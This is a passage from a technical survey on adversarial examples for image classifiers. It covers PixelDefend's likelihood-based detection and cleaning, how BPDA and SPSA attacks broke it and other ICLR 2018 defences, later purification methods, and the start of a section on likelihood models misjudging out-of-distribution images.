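# Generative models as detectors and generators of adversarial examples, and why they are hard to train

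## Adversarial examples, likelihood models and generative adversarial networks

An adversarial example is an input altered or built so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, mislabels it while a person would still label it correctly. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint to notice, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. Adversarial examples can work even when the classifier does not receive the exact altered pixels. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and found that the classifier still mislabelled a large fraction of them.

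Generative models learn the distribution of a dataset and can then produce new data like it. A model that assigns a probability to every image might detect adversarial examples by their low probability, and one that produces convincing images might also produce adversarial ones. In *Generative Models for Security*, Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021) counted the papers that combine generative models with security and found a marked rise from 2017, when the first of the methods described below appeared.

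### Budgets, access and adaptive attacks

Some formal definitions of an adversarial example include a human judge. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, write the machine as f₁ and the human annotator as f₂. An input x* is an adversarial version of x when f₁(x*) ≠ f₁(x), f₂(x*) = f₂(x), and the two inputs are close in the features that a person uses. Nobody can consult a person at every step of an automated attack, so experiments use a plain distance D instead. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition, in which x′ is adversarial if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier mislabels x′. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make. The definition assumes that no change within this budget alters the true class.

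The most common distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 lets the attacker change every value by at most 8. On a scale from 0 to 1 the same budget is 8/255, or 0.031, and papers use both scales. (The ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, limits the total change instead of the change per value.) Budgets also differ between datasets, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and the budget. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in near black and white, the digits stay readable after much larger changes, and Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, eight times as much.

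Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real attackers poorly. Someone writing malware, for instance, only needs the program to keep working. They defend the convention on the grounds that a classifier that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, the convention doesn't help with an input that a generator builds from scratch, because there is no original to measure from and only a person can confirm the true label.

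An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute how each colour value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs, but can attack a substitute model and reuse the results, since adversarial examples for one network often work on another. The gap between the two kinds of attack is large even for a network that resists attacks fairly well. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that its classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept an accuracy of 46% against a white-box attack and 64% against black-box attacks that used a substitute model.

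Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the design of a system and lacks only the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to defences against adversarial examples, which must withstand an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack must come after the defender has fixed every detail, and that any later change to the defence requires a new attack.

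Defensive distillation, an early training method, shows why researchers insist on this. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that in its first tests it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%, and shrank the gradients that those attacks needed by a factor of 10³⁰. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) records that a new attack defeated it within a year. The misclassified inputs had existed all along, and the defence had only blocked the usual way of finding them, a failure that researchers call obfuscated gradients.

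Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because the worst case within a budget is usually intractable to compute and a better attack can only lower the figure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends pooling attacks image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks succeed on opposite halves of the test images, either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but pooling them gives 0%, which is what an attacker who can try both will achieve.

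### The standard attacks, and training against them

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the true label y. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise the loss, and the method moves every value by the full budget in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of this crude step to linearity. If part of a network computes a weighted sum w·x, then adding ε · sign(w) to the input raises the sum by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n even though each value changes by the same small amount. With 3,072 inputs and a budget of 0.031, the sum moves by about 96 times the average weight. At ε = 0.25, the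 method made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits.

Kurakin and colleagues applied the step repeatedly. Each round recomputes the gradient, changes each pixel value by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, and clips the result to stay inside the budget. They used ten rounds for a budget of 8. Mądry and colleagues used a similar method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starting from random points inside the budget. They ran it from 100,000 starting points on individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The result supports this conjecture for their networks but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't cover defences that make the gradients unreliable.

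The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the label, rather than fixing a budget in advance. It minimises ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with x + δ still a valid image. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who presented the attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaced the awkward label condition with a penalty term and used gradient descent to reduce distance and penalty together. This takes far longer than a single gradient step but finds much smaller perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still states the attacker's problem in the same form.

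Adversarial training is the most direct answer to all of these. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training of the parameters θ on the attacked images. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch, replaces the originals with the attacked images, and updates the network. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with single-step attacks mixed in with clean images, and the error on attacked MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise. When the adversarially trained network did err, its average confidence was 81.4%, so a defender could not rely on low confidence alone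 to detect attacks.

The best published robustness figures still come from adversarial training. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathered the 186 adversarially trained models listed on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four white-box and black-box attacks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The most robust model in each category scores as follows.

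| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy of the same model without attack | Best ordinary classifier, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four models use MeanSparse, a technique from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published a month before Bunzel's survey, ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10, so the top model depends on when and how one reads the leaderboard. Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024, which suggests a plateau of about two years, at least in submissions. Older attacks are also still used. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results under fast gradient sign, PGD and Carlini–Wagner at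 8/255, and adds AutoAttack as the most reliable test.

A robust accuracy above 75% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would beat every entry on the 2026 leaderboard, so a defence from 2017 or 2018 that reported one was probably tested against a weak attack. The comparison is less direct for detectors, which can reject an input instead of labelling it.

### Likelihoods and samples

An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence of numbers x₁, …, xₙ and applies the chain rule of probability:

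p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

For a photograph, the sequence typically runs pixel by pixel, row by row. At each position, a neural network takes the earlier values and outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible next values. The product of the probabilities assigned to the image's actual values is p(x), the likelihood of the whole image. This can be calculated for any image of the right size, whether it is an ordinary photograph, an adversarial example or random noise.

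Maximum likelihood training chooses the parameters that maximize the sum of log p(x) over the training images. The chain rule splits this objective into predictions of each colour value from the previous ones. Every true value is available during training, so a convolutional network with suitable masks can make all these predictions at once, but sampling proceeds one pixel at a time. The objective raises the probability of the training images and constrains the probability of everything else only because all probabilities must sum to one.

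Image likelihoods are extremely small, so researchers report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a more likely image. A 32 × 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at 3.0 bits per dimension its negative log-likelihood is 9,216 bits and p(x) is 2⁻⁹²¹⁶, or about 10⁻²⁷⁷⁴. A model that gave all 256 possible values equal probability at every position would score exactly 8. For an image of this size, a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension comes to 307 bits, a factor of roughly 10⁹² in probability. A high likelihood does not guarantee a good picture. Bauer and Bindschaedler point out that background colour alone can change the likelihood a great deal, and that images of fairly low likelihood can look clearer and more realistic to people.

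A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks and involves no such calculation. The generator G takes a latent vector z, a short list of random numbers, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data. The two train against each other on one objective:

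min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images x and the second over random latent vectors z. Discriminator updates raise the total by pushing D(x) towards 1 and D(G(z)) towards 0, while generator updates lower it by changing the images so that D(G(z)) rises. At the ideal solution, the generated images have the same distribution as the data and D outputs ½ everywhere. Real training often stops well short of that, for instance when the generator produces only a few kinds of image. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, and Wiyatno and colleagues warn readers not to confuse it with the defence called adversarial training.

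An autoregressive model returns a likelihood for any input, whereas a GAN returns samples but no likelihood. The GAN's discriminator does not provide one either. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data is the density of real images and p_G that of generated ones. This output depends only on the ratio of the two densities, and at the ideal solution it equals ½ for every image the generator can produce. A defender can therefore score a suspicious image directly with an autoregressive model, but with a GAN has to search for a latent vector z from which the generator produces a similar image and then measure how close the match is. A GAN is more convenient for an attacker, because it produces an image in a single pass and the attacker can follow gradients from the classifier's output back to z.

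### The off-manifold hypothesis and the scoring of detectors

Most detectors that use generative models rest on the hypothesis that adversarial perturbations push images off the data manifold, the tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays that natural images fill. A classifier trains only on the manifold, so its behaviour elsewhere is more or less accidental. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village that holds up on natural data and is "exposed as a fake" at points of low probability. Wiyatno and colleagues offer the same account as one explanation among several, and draw a comparison with optical illusions, which exploit habits of perception that serve people well on ordinary scenes. If the hypothesis is right, adversarial examples should have low likelihood, and a density model should detect them. The hypothesis also suggests a defence called purification,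 in which a generative model moves the image back towards the manifold before the classifier receives it.

Classifiers also make errors on the manifold. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey mislabels 6.4% of the unmodified test photographs, which are natural images. An attacker who can search natural-looking images for such errors never has to leave the manifold, so even a perfect density model would not detect the attack. Trained density models are also imperfect. Whether an image is off the manifold depends on the true distribution of images, but the detector relies on a trained model's likelihoods, which may be wrong for exactly the images it needs to detect.

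Whether a detector works is an empirical question. A detector gives each input a score, such as bits per dimension, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under the curve is the probability that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

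A detector with a large area under the ROC curve can still be useless if adversarial inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector that flags 90% of adversarial inputs at a false-positive rate of 5% will catch 90 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 inputs and raise 4,995 false alarms. The curve also depends on the attack used to generate the adversarial inputs. An attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the loss and search for inputs that the classifier mislabels and the detector passes, and the curve for those inputs may be very different from the published one.

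## PixelDefend, a detector and cleaner built on an autoregressive image model

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) directly tested the off-manifold hypothesis in *PixelDefend*. They trained an autoregressive model on ordinary images and checked whether it assigned lower likelihoods to adversarial examples. They then used the same model to repair suspicious images before classification. The paper appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), but two groups had broken the method by February of that year.

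Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, Song and colleagues suspected that the images share a property that doesn't depend on the classifier. If that property is low probability under the training distribution, every classifier trained on the same data is equally unprepared for them. They compared this to training a network on MNIST digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

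PixelDefend used a PixelCNN, a convolutional autoregressive network, as its density model. The model was trained on the same images as the classifier, without adversarial examples or information about the attacks. Its code was based on PixelCNN++, a later version that describes each prediction with a smooth curve. PixelDefend replaced the curve with 256 separate probabilities, one for each possible colour value, and this change mattered for the cleaning step.

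### Ranking an image against the training set

A raw likelihood is hard to interpret, so the detector compares it with the likelihoods of the training images. Suppose there are N training images X₁, …, X_N and a new input X′. The detector counts the training images that are no more likely than the input:

T = number of i with p(Xᵢ) ≤ p(X′)

and converts the count into a p-value:

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

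CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 249 of them are no more likely than the input, then p = 250/50,001, or about 0.005. An input that is less likely than every training image gets the lowest possible value, 1/50,001.

The formula rests on a permutation argument. If the new image came from the same source as the training images, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 images. Its p-value would then be uniform between 0 and 1, and a detector that flags images with p-values at or below 0.005 would wrongly flag about one clean image in 200. However, the PixelCNN was trained on the other N images but not the new one, so an overfitted model would rank new images too low. Song and colleagues checked for this with the CIFAR-10 test images and found that the p-values were almost uniform.

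PixelDefend's test needs only one suspicious image, whereas an earlier statistical test of the same hypothesis needed a large batch. PixelDefend's test also doesn't use the classifier's confidence, which an attacker may be able to manipulate.

### What the detector flagged

The experiments used a ResNet, a standard image classifier, with 92% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Song and colleagues attacked it at a budget of 8 with the fast gradient sign method, its repeated version, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier's decision boundaries by flat surfaces and steps towards the nearest one. They also tested the classifier on images with random noise of the same size.

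The p-values separated clean images well from those altered by noise or either version of the sign method, which all make fairly large changes. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner make smaller changes, and their images were harder to tell from clean ones, though their p-values were still clearly not uniform.

Detecting random noise is an odd success, because the noise did little harm and the ResNet still classified 87.3% of the noisy images correctly. Of the 10,000 noisy test images, 9,874 scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of the clean ones. A detector with its threshold there would reject almost every noisy image, including most of those the ResNet classified correctly.

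Random noise is easy to detect because no model can predict it. The noise here adds a random whole number from −8 to 8 to each colour value, which makes 17 equally likely outcomes. Encoding the noise alone therefore requires log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits per value on average (slightly less where values hit the ends of the colour scale), whereas clean test images average 3.0 bits per value. Any reasonable density model would detect this noise, whether or not it had learned anything about the objects in the images. But an attacker chooses the perturbation, and this calculation does not rule out one that the model can easily predict.

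Song and colleagues reply that current networks happen to be robust to noise, but that nothing in the data guarantees it. To show this, they define a modified ResNet that outputs a random label whenever an image scores 4.5 bits or more. They calculate that it would classify about 90.6% of clean test images correctly, but only 11.0% of noisy ones. Their argument is correct, but nobody would deploy such a classifier. With an ordinary classifier, the p-value measures how unusual an image is, not how likely the classifier is to get it wrong.

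They also concede that the PixelCNN is sensitive in one direction only. It readily detects changes that lower the likelihood and tends to miss changes that raise it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned this into an attack. They first confirmed the original finding with a PixelCNN of their own. At a threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension, which flagged 1% of clean images, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made by PGD at a budget of 8. They then changed the attacker's objective to

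minimise J(x) + λ · ℓ(x)

where J is the classifier's margin in favour of the true label, ℓ is the negative log-likelihood under the PixelCNN, and λ sets the balance between them. The attack was otherwise the same PGD. At the same threshold, the detector now caught 0% of the adversarial examples, which had become more likely than the natural images they came from.

So there are misclassified images close to ordinary photographs that the PixelCNN rates as entirely normal. The earlier attacks had missed them because nothing in their objective rewarded likelihood. A two-sided test that also flagged suspiciously likely images would probably not help for long, since the attacker could aim for an average likelihood instead. (Likelihood models can also rate wholly unfamiliar pictures as more likely than their own training data, without any attacker.)

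### Cleaning an image value by value

A detector can only reject an image. A system that must give an answer needs the right label in spite of the attack, and for this Song and colleagues proposed purification. They look for an image X* that solves

maximise p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

where X is the input and ε_defend is a budget for the defender, the largest change the cleaning may make to any colour value. If the budget is too small, the cleaning can't undo the attack. If it is too large, every image drifts towards the same highly probable picture and loses its content. Song and colleagues used 16 on CIFAR-10, on purpose larger than the attacker's 8.

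Finding the best X* exactly is intractable, so PixelDefend settles for a greedy approximation:

1. Start at the top left corner and go through the image row by row, pixel by pixel, and within each pixel through the colour channels.
2. Take the input's colour value x at this position and allow every value from x − 16 to x + 16 that lies between 0 and 255.
3. Run the PixelCNN on the image as cleaned so far, which gives a probability for each of the 256 possible values here.
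4. Write the most probable allowed value into the image and move on.

If one value in the input is 120, for example, the cleaner may choose anything from 104 to 136. Every later prediction then depends on the chosen value. The procedure is nearly the same as sampling a new image from the PixelCNN, except that the new image has to stay close to the input. The cleaner never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss combinations of values that are more likely overall.

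Song and colleagues also tried gradient-based search with L-BFGS-B, a standard method for constrained problems. They ran it 100 times from random starting points on each of ten attacked test images. Most runs failed to make the images more likely, and many made them less likely. Song and colleagues blamed the PixelCNN's rugged gradient landscape. The greedy method needs no gradient because it picks the most probable allowed value directly from the 256 probabilities. Uesato and colleagues later got gradient search to work by returning to the smooth output curves of PixelCNN++. At least part of the difficulty therefore came from Song and colleagues' use of 256 separate probabilities as the model's output, which leaves no slope to follow from one colour value to the next.

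The greedy cleaner substantially raised the likelihood of attacked images, though not to the level of normal ones. The detector could barely distinguish cleaned DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images from normal images. Even with a fast method for generating from PixelCNNs, the cleaner processed only 3.6 CIFAR-10 images a second on one graphics card, so the 10,000 test images take about 46 minutes.

Cleaning also damages unattacked images, so an adaptive variant cleans only those that score at least 3.2 bits per dimension. Song and colleagues tuned this threshold on the same attacks they later tested, and they admit that the variant is no longer strictly independent of the attack.

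### Results against attacks that ignored the cleaning step

The following accuracies are for CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8. VGG is another standard classifier. Feature squeezing is a defence that needs much less computation. It reduces the number of colours and then smooths the image.

| Configuration | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Repeated sign method | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
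| Plain ResNet | 92% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| ResNet with feature squeezing | 84% | 20% | 0% | 75% | 78% |
| ResNet, adversarial training on single steps | 91% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet, adversarial training on repeated steps | 87% | 52% | 32% | 48% | 42% |
| Plain ResNet with PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% |
| Plain VGG with PixelDefend | 82% | 62% | 61% | 76% | 79% |
| ResNet, adversarial training on single steps, with adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 70% | 70% | 81% | 80% |

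Song and colleagues judge each configuration by its lowest accuracy under any attack they tested. PixelDefend raises the plain ResNet from 0% to 46%, and adversarial training combined with the adaptive variant reaches 70%, compared with 32% for the best defence without PixelDefend. At a budget of 16, the corresponding gain is from 6% to 56%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, accuracy rises from 63% to 84% at a budget of 25. A robust accuracy of 70% on CIFAR-10 would be only about five points below the best model on the 2026 leaderboard.

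However, the attacker in these experiments had access to the classifier but did not know about the cleaning step. Song and colleagues computed the adversarial examples against the classifier alone, then passed them through PixelDefend. For the 32% baseline, the attacker had the gradients of the complete system, so the comparison of 70% with 32% favours PixelDefend. The baseline was also weak for an adversarially trained network. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% for their own under white-box attack, though with a different network and training schedule.

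Feature squeezing, which uses no generative model, does about as well as PixelDefend in the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner columns. Both attacks stop soon after they cross the decision boundary, so almost any small alteration may be enough to push the image back. The PixelCNN shows a clear benefit only against the sign methods, which use the full perturbation budget.

Song and colleagues did consider an end-to-end attack, one that targets the cleaner and the classifier together, and gave three reasons for thinking that it would be hard:

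- To get gradients through the cleaner, one has to write out its whole sequence of PixelCNN evaluations as one extremely deep network. The gradients vanished on the way back, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It took about 10 hours to process 100 images, and none of them fooled PixelDefend.
- Gradient search had already failed to maximise the PixelCNN's likelihood, so they expected gradient-based attacks on the combined system to struggle too.
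- The PixelCNN and the classifier train separately and share no parameters. A change that fools the classifier should therefore rarely be one that also makes the image more likely.

They promised to release their code and invited others to attack it.

### Obfuscated gradients, and a way around them

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner concluded that PixelDefend, like defensive distillation before it, had only obfuscated its gradients. They distinguish three ways this can happen. Gradients shatter when the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. They become random when the defence makes random choices each time it runs. They vanish or explode when the defence applies a network repeatedly, as PixelDefend does.

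They also list warning signs. An attacker with more knowledge can do everything that one with less can, so a white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box attack. An iterative attack should beat a single-step one, and an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. PixelDefend's own results contained a similar sign. An attacker who ignored the cleaning step cut the plain ResNet's accuracy to 46%, while the attack that accounted for the cleaning step failed on all 100 images it tried. The second attacker could have copied the first, so the failure points to a weak search method and is very little evidence that the defence works.

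Their way around the problem is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Write g for the cleaner and f for the classifier, so that the full system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker needs is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇f evaluated at g(x)

where J_g(x), the matrix of the cleaner's derivatives, is the part that vanishes. But the cleaner is supposed to return nearly the same image, so g(x) ≈ x. The derivative of the function that returns its input unchanged is the identity matrix. BPDA puts the identity in place of J_g(x) and gets

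∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The attacker cleans the current image with PixelDefend, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to adjust the uncleaned image. The attacker then clips the result to the perturbation budget and repeats. The gradient is approximate, so each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps if the gradient points in roughly the right direction.

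The attack still has to run PixelDefend itself in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation in both directions, the attack was completely ineffective. Replacing PixelDefend in both directions amounts to attacking the classifier alone, much as Song and colleagues had done. The attack needs the cleaned image, which an attacker can compute without differentiating PixelDefend.

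PixelDefend is an especially good target for BPDA because its cleaner may not change any value by more than 16. This limit is meant to preserve the image's content, but it also keeps g(x) close to x. The attack is also practical to run. The cleaner processes 3.6 images a second, so 100 steps on one image take about 28 seconds of cleaning, compared with roughly six minutes per image for the failed end-to-end attack.

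*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that BPDA cut the classifier's accuracy from 95% without an attack to 9% at a perturbation budget of 8. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a PixelCNN++ because a trained one was available, and converted its smooth output into 256 probabilities, so their re-test did not exactly copy the original defense. They also put PixelDefend in front of a classifier trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, and found the combination no more robust than the classifier alone. This result is the most damaging, because Song and colleagues had presented PixelDefend with adversarial training as their best configuration and reported that it sometimes doubled accuracy.

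Uesato and colleagues, working independently at DeepMind, reached almost the same figure by a different route. Their attack never computes a gradient of the system. It draws a random pattern v of +1s and −1s, runs the full defence on x + δv and on x − δv, and compares the two losses. If the first loss is lower, the pattern points in a useful direction. Averaging over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient, which the attacker then uses as in PGD. Statisticians call the method simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%. (The starting figure is higher than the 46% of the original paper because Uesato and colleagues used a version of their own, with gradient-based cleaning, and they warn that exact values may depend on such details.)

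The two attacks agree, which is good evidence that the result is not an artifact of BPDA. As a control, Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA against an adversarially trained network. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. SPSA therefore found almost no weaknesses that adversarial training had hidden from gradient-based attacks.

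The two attacks largely answer the three reasons for thinking an end-to-end attack would be hard. Neither differentiates through the cleaner, so vanishing gradients don't matter. Gradient search stopped being a problem once the model had a smooth output. Against the third reason, the attack on the detector found images that were both misclassified and more likely than the originals. It may well be true that few random changes do both, but an attacker needs only one and can search for it deliberately.

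PixelDefend did make attacks slower. SPSA runs the defence many times for each step, and each run includes a full cleaning. Uesato and colleagues regard this slowness as another way of hiding adversarial examples, since a longer search might well find more of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner likewise count two defences as equally robust if attacks succeed equally often against both, even if one takes ten seconds to break and the other takes one.

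### The nine ICLR defences

PixelDefend was one of nine defences in the same re-test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attacks. They excluded two papers with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security.

| Defence | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
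| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a string of bits | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects unusual distances between an input and its neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compress, crop or rebuild the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units of the network | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Random | 0% |
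| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards higher likelihood | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Rebuilds the image with a GAN | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples from an earlier network | None | 15% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because their datasets and budgets differ. The input transformations and random resizing use ImageNet, Defense-GAN uses the much easier MNIST, and the last row uses half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The re-test defeated six of these completely and Defense-GAN in part.

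Different gradient problems needed different attacks. Against random defences, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws (Expectation over Transformation). The team behind random resizing had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. The attackers needed no special method against the detector in the second row, because it missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

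Thermometer encoding shows that a defence can also make an adversarially trained classifier less robust. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The network had trained against a weaker attack designed for the encoding, and the robustness it gained did not carry over to BPDA.

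Athalye and Carlini (2018) say in their conference slides that they first reproduced each paper's claims with the original attacks and showed their results to the papers' authors, so it is unlikely that they only broke faulty copies of the defenses. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), examined two more image cleaners, Pixel Deflection (no relation to PixelDefend) and the High-level representation Guided Denoiser, and found neither of them robust. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, and unmodified PGD on the whole system cut accuracy to 0%.

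### Later autoregressive models and later cleaners

A later defence, *Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples*, keeps the autoregressive cleaner but changes the order of the pixels. In a row-by-row scan, the pixel above the current one comes a full row earlier in the sequence, although the two are neighbours in the image. The paper instead follows a Hilbert curve, a winding path that keeps nearby pixels closer together in the sequence. In one of its examples, the new order recovers the correct label of an attacked image of a truck where PixelDefend fails. A better order may well improve the cleaning, but it doesn't protect against BPDA as long as the cleaned image stays close to the input.

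Autoregressive image models have since moved away from predicting one pixel at a time. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) describes the progression from PixelCNN to models that predict short sequences of discrete codes, or whole images from coarse to fine, and uses a coarse-to-fine model as a classifier. A cleaner built on discrete codes would have a new weak point, the tokenizer that turns an image into codes. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) points out that attacks on a tokenizer affect every model that depends on it, and trains tokenizers to give an image and its adversarial version the same codes.

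Purification now mostly uses other generative models. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists PixelDefend among the early examples and describes diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, as the typical choice now. Its own method uses a network that reconstructs hidden patches of an image from the rest. Dou, Gao and colleagues found that faint adversarial perturbations badly disturb these reconstructions, and their method adjusts the input to reduce the disturbance. The idea is close to PixelDefend's, but the method corrects disturbed relations between patches instead of low likelihood.

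BPDA is still a common check on such defences. *PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes a cleaner without randomness and tests it with 20 and 200 BPDA steps, and *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) applies BPDA to six defences for tokenizers. Passing the check is weaker evidence of robustness than it was in 2018, because the identity approximates a cleaner well only if the cleaner changes images little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several cleaners on clean images and found that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, while diffusion models alter the images considerably. BPDA remains effective against blurring and JPEG compression but is much less effective against diffusion models.

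An attacker with enough memory can compute the gradients of such a cleaner far more accurately. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purification defences as particularly susceptible to such attacks. *FlowPure* (2025) tested its own cleaner and others against both BPDA and a stronger attack that uses exact gradients of a surrogate for the cleaning process. Under the stronger attack, robust accuracy fell to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100, and the paper concludes that none of these cleaners is practically viable against an attacker with full gradient access.

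## When an image model gives unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood

PixelDefend relies on a likelihood model to recognise images unlike the model's training data. A year after it appeared, a group at DeepMind tested whether such models can do this when no attacker is involved, and the models failed. Researchers call inputs from a different source than the training data out-of-distribution inputs.

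### The house-number experiment

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained generative models on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and then scored images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs of the same size. They looked most closely at Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a latent vector of equal length with a simple distribution p_z, usually a Gaussian. Its log-density is

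log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the second term accounts for how much the network stretches space around x.

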